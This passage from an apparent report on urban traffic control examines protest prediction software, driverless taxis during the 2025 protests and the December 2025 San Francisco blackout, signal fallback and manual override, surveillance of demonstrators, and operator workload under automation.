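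The next day, San Francisco already knew of three demonstrations happening that day and activated a joint information centre for the rest of the week. Piedmont Exedra's *SF Mayor Lurie responds to Sunday violence* (2025) adds that the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) would keep announcing effects on its services through social media and the city's alert system. These messages help people choose another route, but someone first has to find out which streets have closed.

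### Predicting protests from the web

In 2020, Siemens Mobility, a maker of traffic control equipment, offered software to warn cities earlier about unscheduled gatherings such as protests. ITS International's *Siemens is developing wide-ranging new AI applications* (2020) describes how the program, Eventflow, searches the web for formal and informal information about unofficial events. An agency could use the warning to prepare signs, post transit routes online or send them to a mapping service. The article claims that AI had "recently made a difference" in managing traffic around such gatherings.

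Siemens Mobility's *Eventflow* (2020), a promotional flyer, lists automated responses among the software's benefits and describes an interface through which traffic management systems could receive its predictions. But Priscilla Boyd, a senior manager at Siemens, told Traffic Technology Today that using predictions to control traffic was the company's ultimate goal. Signs and signal timings would change in advance, with engineers and operators "validating everything along the way". The software she described found events, predicted their popularity and suggested ways to lessen their impact.

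None of these accounts gives results or names a city that used Eventflow during a protest. No independent evaluation appears to have been published, so the vendor is the only source for the claim that it made a difference. A fair test would compare the software's predictions with what happened, including protests it missed and online calls to protest that few people answered. It would also have to measure how much earlier staff acted than if they had read the same posts themselves.

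In San Francisco, such a program might well have found the call to gather on Sansome Street. It could hardly have predicted the standoff one block away and the small groups across downtown three hours later, because both depended on what protesters and police did that evening.

### Driverless taxis in the June 2025 protests

Driverless taxis must also deal with demonstrations, but they have no driver on board to see a crowd and turn around. On 8 June, protesters in Los Angeles set fire to several cars belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) reports that five cars were burned. Waymo kept its service running elsewhere in the city but stopped its cars from driving into downtown (404 Media, 2025). The company also had to work out with police when it could remove the damaged cars, which were obstructions in the meantime.

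In San Francisco, somebody covered a Waymo in graffiti, and the company limited trips in places where protesters might gather. Waymo told CBS News that its cars had probably not been deliberate targets but "happened to be present" (*San Francisco ICE protests prompt Waymo to curtail robotaxi service*). Activists quoted by Gazetteer SF linked the attacks to older objections to driverless cars. The same article reports that Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, also kept its vehicles away from protest areas.

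Keeping cars out of an area is a crude response, but it works without requiring an understanding of the event. It can come too late, as in Los Angeles, where Waymo's cars were already burning when it withdrew the service. Withdrawal can also strand passengers, and blocking off too large an area removes transport that people may need to leave a protest.

City officials complain instead that they could not get Waymo to act. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, records that the city sent driverless-car companies several "avoid the area" messages between 3 and 7 o'clock on 8 June 2025. Emergency dispatchers then spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders without getting an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

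The filing does not name the event. The protest on Sansome Street is the obvious candidate because it took place on the same day and led Waymo to restrict its service. But the crowd gathered at about 18:00, so if the filing refers to the afternoon, the protest overlaps with the reported period by only an hour. Earlier gatherings or preparations for the evening could account for the rest of that period. SFMTA also does not say what the cars were doing, so the calls are good evidence of poor communication but do not show that a car delayed an ambulance at the protest.

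Sending the city's messages directly to the cars' software would avoid the phone calls. The city's emergency management and fire departments recommended this, but a Waymo manager would not commit to it at a public hearing in March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that city officials expect the company to obey electronic boundaries around emergency scenes under a state law, AB 1777. Such a boundary suits a fire at one address better than a march, where staff would have to redraw it every few minutes as the crowd moved. A car already inside the boundary also needs a way out that avoids the crowd.

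Large crowds still caused problems for driverless cars a year after the protests. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in a parking area at the 2026 Fourth of July fireworks. Lurie said others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. He asked the state to require companies to prove that their driverless cars can handle large crowds before deploying them. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other major events, including World Cup matches. The fireworks had a fixed date and a familiar location, so a lack of warning cannot explain the failure.

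### Crowd data and freedom of assembly

The march calculation requires the column's length, speed and position, but not anyone's identity. A camera could measure these on the spot and send only the numbers to the control room. But most cities already have cameras that send video, which can show how close a crowd is to a crush or who attended.

Seoul's experience after the Itaewon disaster suggests that the safety argument is strong, even if counts are unreliable in the densest crowds. Police also have a legitimate interest in finding someone who drives a car into a march. Civil-liberties groups object that people may stay away from lawful protests if they expect the police to record their attendance. This harm can occur even if no officer misuses the footage, because people decide whether to attend without knowing who will see it.

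San Diego's street lights show how a traffic system can become a policing tool. The city installed thousands of lights with cameras and sensors, presenting them as a way to save energy and collect data on traffic and parking. In 2020, police used the footage to investigate people at the Black Lives Matter protests. The department defended the cameras as a tool for investigating serious crimes after they happened, not for watching people live. Critics answered that residents had never agreed to police use. The mayor ordered the cameras switched off later that year, and in 2022 the city adopted an ordinance that requires public review and council approval of surveillance technology. In 2023, the council approved a new network with license plate readers.

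A plate reader records a vehicle's number, the place and the time. On the side street in the example, it would log 600 vehicles an hour, including those of residents, delivery drivers and people caught in the diversion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches through Flock Safety, an American company whose network lets police forces search one another's readers. In some of the log entries it examined, officers had given little more than the word "protest" as the reason, so an auditor could not tell whether they suspected a crime.

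Data collected about demonstrators can affect them long after a march. In 2005, British police stopped John Catt, a peace campaigner in his eighties with no criminal record, after a plate reader flagged his car, which officers had linked to demonstrations in Brighton. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights found that police had violated his right to privacy by keeping records of his protest attendance in a database on extremism, but it did not ban plate readers.

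Washington's regulations on police cameras bar operators from focusing on the flyers and handbills that demonstrators carry. This protects demonstrators from one kind of scrutiny but does little to prevent software from searching footage of the whole crowd later.

Newer sources of data need similar limits. Driverless cars depend on video cameras, as 404 Media notes in its report on the Los Angeles fires, so they can record a protest while passing it. A program like Eventflow, which gathers informal posts about planned protests, gives engineers a list of streets but could just as easily give police a list of events and organisers. Traffic staff need only the place, time and rough attendance, and the agency could use the contract to limit the data to those details.

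Deciding how long to keep video is harder. It stops being useful for setting signals within minutes of the march passing, which is a reason to delete it the same day. But someone injured in the crowd, or beaten by an officer, may need the footage weeks later. A city could keep recordings out of routine searches, release them only for a specific complaint or investigation, and publish the number of requests.

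## Falling back to simpler control and handing signals to people

A signalled junction has several simpler layers of control beneath the software that chooses phases. These layers respond to equipment faults, such as two conflicting greens, a lost data link or a power cut. None of them responds when software that is working normally makes a bad choice, such as giving a long green towards a street full of marchers, so a person has to notice the mistake and take over.

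| What goes wrong | What takes over | Who can still change the signals |
|---|---|---|
| The link to the control room fails | A plan stored in the roadside cabinet | Somebody at the cabinet |
| Two conflicting greens appear | Flashing lights | A technician, after a repair |
| Mains power fails at a junction with a battery | Normal or flashing operation until the battery runs out | Somebody at the cabinet, and the control room if the link still has power |
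| Mains power fails at a junction without a battery | Nothing, so the signals go dark | Nobody, though an officer can direct traffic by hand |
| The software chooses a permitted but harmful phase | Nothing | An operator or officer who notices |

### Limits on the timing of each light

Every phase has a minimum green because, FHWA explains, a stopped vehicle needs enough time to start moving and get partly across the junction before the yellow appears. The yellow warns drivers who are still approaching. FHWA credits well-timed yellow lights with 36–50% less red-light running, 8–14% fewer crashes overall and 12% fewer crashes with injuries.

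Caltrans (2026) recommends a yellow of three to six seconds and does not let its length vary from one cycle to the next within the same plan. Without this rule, software that minimises delay might shorten the yellow. The all-red interval may grow when a detector predicts that a driver will run the red light, but it may not shrink. A learned controller can therefore choose when to end a green, but it cannot change how long the junction is given to clear.

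These limits still allow very poor timing. If the minimum green is 7 seconds and the yellow and all-red together take 5, a controller that changes phase at every opportunity spends 42% of its time clearing the junction.

The opposite mistake is to hold a green for too long. Controllers have a maximum green to prevent this, but according to the Siemens manual for the ST950 controller, the maximum green timers normally have no effect when a central computer is in charge. If the central system holds one phase for ten minutes, 100 vehicles will queue on a cross street that carries 600 an hour, and the local controller will not end the green. Engineers who connect a learned controller this way need to set their own time limit in the central software.

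### The conflict monitor and flashing lights

The conflict monitor, which some manuals call a malfunction management unit, is separate hardware. MARC (2023), the regional planning body for Kansas City, says that all junctions have one and that it can override the controller. The monitor checks the electrical outputs to the lamps against a card that records which greens may appear together. If the north–south and east–west green lamps both have power, it sets the whole junction flashing. The ST950 has two processors that each check for conflicting greens, and either can request a shutdown.

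The monitor checks voltages, however, so it can miss a signal that faces the wrong traffic. Jefferson County's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic at a signalized* (2021), a question-and-answer page from Colorado, notes that crashes and strong winds occasionally turn signals this way. Drivers on two crossing streets could then both see a green light even though every voltage is correct. This is more likely during a storm.

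The monitor also depends on the card being right. Washington State's transport department certifies each monitor by simulating voltage failures and conflicting outputs (WSDOT, 2024). The tester uses a laboratory card and puts the original back afterwards, so the test is a good check of the device but would not reveal a card that permits the wrong pair of greens at a particular junction. A test on the street can come closer to revealing such an error. The City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) covers whether the monitor detects a displayed pattern and reacts to it, and requires a police officer to control traffic during the test.

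Flashing operation is designed to work without the equipment that may have failed. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires every signal to have a separate flasher and a manual switch to start it. The lights must keep flashing even with both the controller and the monitor removed. Nearly all green lights go dark. The main street usually flashes yellow, which tells drivers to proceed with caution, and the side street flashes red, which works like a stop sign. Engineers can also choose flashing red in every direction.

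TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* calls for flashing red on all sides after a malfunction. It lists drivers' wrong expectations as a possible drawback of flashing yellow on the main street and red on the side street. A driver on the side street may assume that the main street has to stop too. But flashing red on all sides greatly reduces the number of cars a busy junction can handle. At a crossroads with one lane on each approach, normal signals that give each street 40 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle can pass 3,200 cars an hour, at one car every two seconds per lane. If drivers instead stop and take turns, and two cars from opposite sides enter every five seconds, only 1,440 get through. With 2,400 arriving an hour, each queue grows by four cars a minute and is 200 metres long after about seven minutes.

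The change to flashing can also be abrupt. A scheduled change must show a steady yellow before any red, but Caltrans allows the monitor or the manual switch to start the flashing at any moment. A driver a few metres from the stop line may see a green turn straight into a flashing red. That risk is reasonable when the alternative is two conflicting greens, but an officer has reason to wait for a gap in traffic before using the switch.

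In Jefferson County, the lights flash until a technician repairs the fault. Caltrans (2026) advises agencies to keep spare equipment and to have skilled staff available "without undue delay", which leaves each agency to decide how long the lights at a busy junction may keep flashing.

### Local plans when the central link fails

Losing the link to the control room is less serious for a junction than a safety error. RSMP Nordic, an interface standard for traffic signals, classes a safety error as a major fault that puts the controller into failure mode, and a lost connection to the central system as a minor fault. The signals can keep running without the link because, as MARC explains, a controller typically has its own schedule of co-ordinated plans, or can run "free", without co-ordination with its neighbours.

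Co-ordination can slowly deteriorate, though, if a controller loses the connection that keeps its clock accurate, which the Nordic standard covers under the same minor fault. If a clock gains two seconds a day, the offset from the next junction is wrong by 20 seconds after ten days.

Software can also fall back on old data while the link still works. PIARC describes an addition to SCOOT that supplies historical data when detectors are faulty, so the model can keep running. This is sensible for a broken loop detector on an ordinary day, but during an evacuation the historical data no longer matches the traffic on the road.

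Stored plans have the same limitation. FHWA notes that most fixed-time controllers switch plans by time of day, so during a fire at eight in the morning the signals run the morning plan. Suppose two junctions on a main road are 400 metres apart, and the morning plan turns the inner light green 29 seconds after the outer one, so that cars driving into the city at 50 km/h meet both greens. Each green lasts 40 seconds in a 90-second cycle. A car leaving the city at the start of the inner green reaches the outer junction 29 seconds later. The light there has already been red for 18 seconds, and the car waits another 32. Over ten such junctions, it loses more than five minutes.

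Once the road is full, the division of green time matters more than the offset. In the earlier evacuation example, raising the main road's share from 45% to 80% cut the time needed by nearly half. A morning commuter plan is unlikely to give an outbound road anything close to 80%.

A fixed plan is still a reasonable fallback. Misleading detector readings can't affect it, and in the march example it cleared the open street when max-pressure control did not. But engineers wrote it for ordinary demand and open streets. They can partly make up for this by storing a few emergency plans in the cabinet, such as one for traffic leaving a fire zone and another that leaves out a closed approach. Selecting one of these plans still requires a working link or a person at the junction, and a learned controller that switches itself off will not select the right one unless it also receives information about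 what has happened.

### Batteries and dark signals

A battery can keep signals working through a short power cut. Under California's *Public Resources Code section 25403.8*, only signals with light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are eligible for battery backup, which can power either full operation or flashing red. The reason is that LEDs use much less power than old bulbs. Suppose a junction has 16 signal faces with one 10-watt LED lamp lit in each, and the cabinet uses another 100 watts. A battery of 1,300 watt-hours would last five hours. With old 100-watt bulbs, it would last about 46 minutes.

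Flashing the signals extends battery life by only about two hours. If each lamp is lit half the time, the lamps use 80 watts instead of 160, but the cabinet still uses 100 watts, so the battery lasts a little over seven hours. Flashing also reduces the junction's capacity by more than half. Full operation is probably better for a short power cut during the rush hour, and flashing for a long one overnight.

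The backup battery may not power the detectors, cameras or data link. A junction's lights may therefore be working and properly timed while the adaptive software receives no data from it and the control room cannot change its plan. Caltrans advises backup power for most signals with railway preemption, because a dark signal cannot clear cars off the track before a train arrives.

When a signal goes dark, drivers have to rely on right-of-way rules, which differ between countries. Optraffic, which sells portable signals, says that Australian Road Rule 63 requires drivers to treat a blacked-out signal as an uncontrolled junction. Where everybody must stop and take turns, capacity falls as it does under flashing red, but a driver who does not know the area may not notice the dark signal.

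Caltrans bans permanent stop signs at nearly all signals, even as a backup, because a stop sign conflicts with a green light. When the lights go out, crews therefore have to bring temporary signs and remove them before the lights come back.

Portable signals are another option. The vendor Optraffic claims that two people can set up each of its solar-charged sets in under 30 minutes. If that is right, four crews would need about five hours for 40 dark junctions, not counting driving time. This might help after a storm that cuts power for days, but many shorter power cuts would end before the crews finished.

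### Who may take control

An agency needs to decide who is in charge before a signal fails. Caltrans recommends assigning clear responsibility for the hardware, software and timing plans before a signal is installed, recording every timing change, and having a policy that only authorised people may make one. It also recommends planning how each signal will operate during a failure. The options are flashing lights, manual control of the lights, directing traffic by hand, or other devices such as temporary signs.

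FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* offers sample requirements for agencies buying a control system. The requirements allow staff to monitor and control signals from the agency's own traffic management centre, another agency's centre, the roadside cabinet, or a remote location over the internet. This is useful if a fire forces staff to leave the control room, but it also means that two people may send different commands to the same junction.

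An officer may hold traffic at red to let a crowd cross while an operator, who cannot see the crowd, orders a longer green for the diversion route. The officer's command should take precedence, because the officer can see who is in the road. The operator's screen must show that the junction is under local control. Otherwise, the operator may assume the longer green has started and send more traffic towards the junction.

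### Overriding the software from the control room

An operator usually selects a stored plan rather than switching individual lamps. MARC gives a crash or roadworks as typical reasons. The operator first finds the junction on the map and checks what it is doing, ideally with a camera, then selects the plan and confirms that the controller has accepted it. The current phase still has to finish its minimum green, yellow and all-red. A change of offset can take several more cycles, so drivers may not get the full benefit for some minutes.

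Some systems let the central computer force a particular phase. This is faster, but it is also more dangerous because the maximum green time may be switched off. If an operator forces a green for a fire engine and then gets distracted, the cross street stays red until someone releases the phase. Every forced phase should expire after a few minutes unless the operator renews it.

The operator's display matters as much as the available commands. *Traffic Signals* (2012), from South Africa's road signs manual (SARTSM), recommends that the terminal show the current mode of control, the plan number, the cycle length, the offset, any omitted stages (its term for phases), and the minimum and maximum greens. That list is good for a timetable or an actuated controller but is not enough for a learned one. In the march example, every item would look normal, so the operator would also need to know that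 the software had given the north approach three greens in a row and that no car had moved.

A useful handover message would fit on one screen. It would give the reason for the alert, the last few phases and how many cars each one served, any detectors that have stopped reporting, the closures the software has on record, and the plan that will run if nobody responds. An operator dealing with several junctions needs that last item to decide which of them can wait.

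### Police at the cabinet and in the road

Officers can often take over without calling the control room. Toronto's signal cabinets have a police compartment with switches for "hand control" and "manual flash". Under hand control, an officer steps the controller from green to yellow to all-red to the next green. The officer can hold a green for two minutes to empty a street, or keep every approach at red while an ambulance passes.

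Hand control removes some of the protection against human error. In Toronto's repair procedure, the technician ends the yellow by hand after five seconds, which the controller would normally do. An officer who is watching a crowd while pushing a button could easily cut a yellow short. Because the controller still powers the lamps, the conflict monitor can catch two conflicting greens, but it can't catch an officer giving cars a legal green while people are still crossing.

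The officer also needs information that is not visible from the junction. Near railways, for example, Caltrans allows a special light that shows police escorting a parade or funeral that the signal has turned red because a train is coming, not as part of the normal cycle. Without it, an officer might wave the procession through the red light and onto the track. A learned controller can cause similar confusion, for instance by changing the next junction's timing while the officer is sending a long line of cars there.

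If the signals are dark, officers have to direct traffic from the road. They can do better than a four-way stop because they can release one street for 30 or 40 seconds at a time, as a signal does. But if 40 large junctions go dark and each needs two officers, the city needs 80 officers at once, or 240 eight-hour shifts to cover a full day. With 30 officers, it can cover only 15 of the junctions. Some officers may also be busy elsewhere, as the motorcycle police were during the Palisades Fire.

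Ranking the junctions that need officers beforehand would save time. Under California's law on batteries for traffic signals, the state's energy commission is to set priorities for installing them, using factors such as traffic volume, the number of accidents and the presence of children. A city could rank junctions for officers by similar factors, then move those with a charged battery to the end of the list.

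### Returning to automatic control

A junction can be dangerous at the moment it returns to normal, because drivers who have been taking turns for an hour suddenly have to obey the lights again. City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Flash Reset Procedure* (2012) deals with this in a careful sequence:

1. The technician confirms with the dispatcher that the conflict monitor has set the lights flashing, and reports whether police are at the junction.
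2. Before repairing anything, the technician writes down the controller's current interval and the monitor's fault messages. These are the evidence of what went wrong.
3. After the repair, the technician sets the switches in the police compartment to hand control and manual flash, then resets the monitor. The lights continue to flash.
4. The technician advances the controller to the main street's yellow, which drivers cannot see yet.
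5. When traffic and pedestrians allow, the technician ends the flashing, so the steady yellow appears. Five seconds later, the technician advances the controller to all-red.
6. Once everybody has stopped, the technician switches from hand control to automatic, and the next phase gets its green.

California uses fixed times for the same change. If all approaches were flashing red, Caltrans recommends at least six seconds of steady red before the main street gets a green. This works without anybody at the junction, which helps when power returns to 40 junctions at once. Toronto's method is safer at a single junction because the technician waits until traffic has stopped.

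Neither procedure deals with the queues. If an officer has held traffic on a side street for 20 minutes, the software resumes in traffic conditions that may never have appeared in its training. A more cautious return would start with a fixed or actuated plan and switch to the learned controller once the queues have cleared. Staff should also cancel temporary closures in the software, or a reopened street may stay at red.

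### Workload, trust and lost practice

Handover works only if the person has time to respond and knows what to do. Checking alarms takes up much of that time. PIARC attributes the mixed success of automatic incident detection mainly to its relatively high false-alarm rates. At the rates recorded in the M25 radar trial, confirming alerts would take about 49 minutes a day for 13 km of motorway. Ten such stretches would take one person more than eight hours, a full shift.

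Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore or dismiss alarms after too many have been false. In the city with 500 sensors, operators would need two and a quarter hours to check all 162 daily alarms at 50 seconds each. If weeks of false alarms lead them to check only half, chosen more or less at random, they find nine of the 18 real incidents. If the software requires two readings in a row before raising an alarm, they can check all 31 alarms in 26 minutes and find 17 incidents. The stricter detector could therefore help operators find almost twice as many incidents, even though it detects slightly fewer. The share of alarms they ignore is an assumption here, and a city would have to measure it in its own control room.

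People make the opposite mistake, overreliance, when they accept a recommendation because the software is usually right. Suppose the software proposes 200 diversions a year and four are harmful. An operator who approves all 200 without checking them is right 98% of the time, and a supervisor who counts only good outcomes could not easily tell that operator from a careful one. Trainers could test for overreliance by including a few deliberately wrong proposals in a drill and counting how many the operators reject.

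Automation also gives operators less practice at overriding the signals. Suppose a control room's 12 operators each do this in two serious incidents a year, for a total of 24. If software takes over 20 of those incidents, each operator will override the signals about once every three years. The remaining four incidents are also likely to be the hardest, because the software could not handle them.

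During the Palisades Fire, police had to learn an unfamiliar mapping system. That is a different problem from losing an old skill, but drills would help with both. The *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* counts staff training as maintenance, alongside inspecting and replacing signals and detectors. That seems the right way to budget for it, because an operator who has forgotten how to override a junction may be unable to do so in an emergency, just as if the switch were broken.

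### How much to leave to people

A June 2026 Intertraffic article argues that traffic management will always need people, both for their judgement and accountability and to co-ordinate police, bus operators, utilities and local authorities, who may disagree about what should happen. Software can send all of them the same message, but an experienced operator knows whom to call and may have built enough trust over the years to get a quick answer. The article also predicts that skilled operators will become more valuable as automation spreads, because somebody has to know when not to trust the automation.

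This is an opinion piece from a company that organises trade fairs for the traffic industry, and it offers no measurements. Some of its examples are weaker than they seem. An engineer can write a veteran's rule about avoiding a school at collection time into a playbook, so that it isn't lost when the veteran retires. Human judgement can also be slow or wrong, as with the late evacuation order in the Palisades.

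The case for automation is strongest where a task needs constant attention. If one operator checks 300 cameras for five seconds each, a full round takes 25 minutes. A crash just after the operator has moved on could go unseen for nearly all of that time, whereas software can check every picture continuously. Intertraffic acknowledges this advantage and expects authorities under budget pressure to ask why they should pay teams of people to watch screens.

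Automation reduces the work for staff on ordinary days, but a city still needs people during emergencies. A control room that needs one operator on a normal night may need six when a storm knocks out 40 signals, and it can't train the other five that evening. A city could cut routine camera-watching and still keep enough people on call, with regular practice at the signal cabinet and the console. If it cuts staff by as much as routine work falls, it will probably have too few people to take over when the software fails.

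## When many systems ask for help at once: the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco cut power to traffic signals. Hundreds of driverless cars sent questions to a small pool of remote staff, and many answers came too late. Robotaxis such as Waymo's don't control traffic signals, but the blackout is an unusually well-documented case of a handover to people failing across a city. A control room whose operators had to approve decisions for hundreds of junctions could develop a similar queue of unanswered requests.

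### The blackout by the clock

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and takes a turn. In some cases the software also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer.

The fullest records are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Waymo (2026) filed its account on 30 January, and SFMTA replied two weeks later on behalf of the city's transport, emergency management, fire and police departments. The table also includes text messages between Mayor Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, from *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle report reprinted by Mass Transit.

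| Time | City | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some signals are already dark | Cars cross them without notable problems, by the company's account |
| 14:20 | First fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic | |
| 15:00 | Around now, dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | Starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 16:00 | | Tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
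| 17:00 | | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | Ambulance sent towards Natoma and 7th Streets; a disabled Waymo stops it on the way | |
| 17:28 | Staff call the hotline about the ambulance | |
| 17:32 | Crews sent to a fire near Grant Avenue; city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area | |
| 17:43 | Dispatcher calls about a Waymo that is fully blocking Grant Avenue | |
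| 17:46 | Lurie texts Mawakana about a blocked fire engine | |
| 17:53 | Dispatcher is still on hold | |
| 17:55 | Staff call again to ask when a Waymo field team will reach the ambulance | Suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports of stuck cars peak | Parks cars or sends them back to depots |
| 20:24 | | Mawakana texts that "all locations are clear" |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not say what happened to the patient. At the substation, firefighters had to move the Waymo to make room for the units behind them.

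Suspending the service stopped new trips but left the cars on the street. Each one still had to park or drive to a depot, often through more dark junctions. This probably helps explain why reports peaked after the suspension. Returning to depots also concentrated the cars, and one widely shared video showed Waymos standing with their lights blinking outside the company's depot at 14th and Folsom Streets.

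### What the city's own signals and staff did

The signals in much of the affected area went dark, which can cut a busy junction's capacity as sharply as flashing red does. Congestion would therefore have been severe even without driverless cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, police had to manage junctions by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home.

San Francisco's emergency dispatchers also send out SFMTA's civilian traffic officers. When the city activates its emergency operations centre, an SFMTA control room takes on wider tasks, such as choosing routes for emergency vehicles and restoring public transport. SFMTA's filing does not include the number of signals that were dark, the number that had battery power or the number of junctions that had an officer. Without those figures, nobody can work out how much congestion better staffing at the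 junctions would have prevented.

The staff were also busy with other emergencies. Dispatchers received 3,978 calls, about 43% more than on an average day, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars. The fire department had 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with an average of 507. Some came from people stuck in lifts, and others from building alarms that the power cut may have set off.

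### What the counts mean

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars were in the blackout area at some point between 12:00 and 23:00. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of almost two per car. The regulator defines these as stops of at least two minutes where the car cannot continue without outside help. KQED and SFCTA both reported the number of stops as the number of cars, writing of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the whole city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

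Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so together the vehicles were stationary for at least 53 hours. Waymo says the total may include cars that were not held up by dark signals but were waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and that it cannot always tell afterwards whether a car needed help.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This figure measures how many cars needed retrieval but doesn't show how long they blocked the road, so a car that waited 30 minutes in a junction and then drove away counts as a success. Waymo also says its cars "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. That figure counts crossings, so it can include the same junction many times, and it doesn't show how long each crossing took.

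The counts of cars that people had to move also differ. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two more. SFCTA gives a total of at least 63. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders recorded moving a car, and considers that an undercount because staff had more urgent work than keeping records. Waymo and SFMTA may also define a move differently.

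City records contain 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, and one of the blocked vehicles lost 41 minutes. Several reports about the same blockage count as one incident, and complaints without a specific location do not count.

SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. The rise from six to 42 doesn't establish how much the cars contributed, because a dark junction delays every vehicle and a frustrated driver may be quicker to report a robotaxi than an ordinary car. The ambulance and the two fire calls are stronger evidence because the records include the specific obstruction and the times.

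### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance means that people at a distance answer questions from a driverless car without driving it. In a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published, Waymo describes the usual process:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when its software could confidently continue.
2. The system assigns the request to a free agent who holds the right certificate for that kind of question.
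3. The agent looks at the scene and sends advice, such as a path around an obstacle.
4. The car's software accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to the pool.

Waymo says its agents answer in seconds on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent replies. Its agents work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing.

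KQED reported that Waymo "currently employs" 70 remote operators. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) instead says that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, which would take at least 294 employees if each worked 40 hours a week. Waymo's figure dates from February 2026, after the blackout, and covers a fleet of 3,000 cars in several cities. Waymo has not disclosed how many agents were on duty during the blackout, or how many of them were qualified to answer questions about dark signals.

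### A queue in numbers

Suppose all 829 cars send a request at the same moment and 70 agents are free to answer. The agents can handle 70 requests at a time, so they need 12 rounds to reach every car. If each request takes one minute, the last car waits 12 minutes. At three minutes per request, it waits 36.

The handling times are invented. The cars probably wouldn't all ask for help at once, but some agents would be busy with cars in other cities. The table shows how long the last car waits if all 829 ask, and how long it waits if the software can settle nine cases in ten by itself.

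| Agents free | Time per request | 829 requests | 83 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 70 | 3 minutes | 36 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 35 | 1 minute | 24 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 35 | 3 minutes | 72 minutes | 9 minutes |

Reducing the number of requests helps far more than any realistic increase in staff. To answer 829 one-minute requests within two minutes, the company would need 415 agents, most of whom would be idle on a normal evening. If each answer takes three minutes, the company could not meet a two-minute limit even with one agent per car.

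A car may also have to send more than one request. If the next dark junction is 200 metres away, the car can send another request in under a minute. If each of the 829 cars had to request help at ten junctions on its way to the depot, they would send 8,290 requests in total. At a minute per request, 70 agents would need nearly two hours to answer them.

### Why ordinary forecasts miss a shared cause

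In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it plans staffing based on past requests by city and time of day, and on the expected number of trips. This works when requests have independent causes, such as a badly parked lorry on one street and a fallen branch on another.

Suppose each of the 829 cars independently has a 2% chance of needing help at any given moment. On average, 16.6 cars need help, with a standard deviation of

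√(829 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.0

A pool of 30 agents is more than three standard deviations above average demand, so it would rarely be too small. If a blackout made half the fleet ask for help at once, about 415 requests would arrive, or 14 for each agent. The formula doesn't apply in that case because it assumes that cars run into problems independently.

Such a blackout barely changes the long-run average. If it occupies one hour in every thousand, the average rises from 16.6 to about 17.0 cars, and a manager who plans from that average would add one agent at most. To plan for a shared cause, the manager needs to estimate how many cars one event could affect, however rarely it happens.

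The blackout also cut power to Waymo's facilities, so recalling cars became urgent just as conditions on the streets were getting worse. The first-responder hotline slowed down as well. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed this at a public hearing to the surge in requests. Each of these arrangements may have had enough capacity for an isolated problem, but they all depended on the same electricity supply or the same company's staff.

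Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies driverless vehicles, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He noted that some Waymos were blocking others. If seven cars are stopped in a line and agents answer them in random order, the front car has a one in seven chance of being answered first. An answer to any other car is useless until the road ahead of it clears.

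GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary of a Fast Company investigation, describes a cluster of seven cars at Alamo Square and another of six at Fisherman's Wharf. A better queue for help requests would treat each cluster as one problem and put any car blocking an ambulance first.

Soon after the event, Smith suggested other possible causes, such as failed wireless links or cars that rejected the advice they received. Experts who spoke to Axios at the time also suspected a loss of mobile service. Waymo has since attributed the delays to the backlog. This explanation fits the number of cars that later drove on, but outsiders have not been able to check it because the company keeps the detailed records confidential.

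### When stopping is the wrong fallback

When a driverless car cannot continue, its fallback should be to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and stopping. Stopping makes the car less likely to hit somebody, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction creates a risk for everyone who depends on that street.

Waymo told KQED that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. That may well be right, but crash statistics do not include patients waiting for a delayed ambulance.

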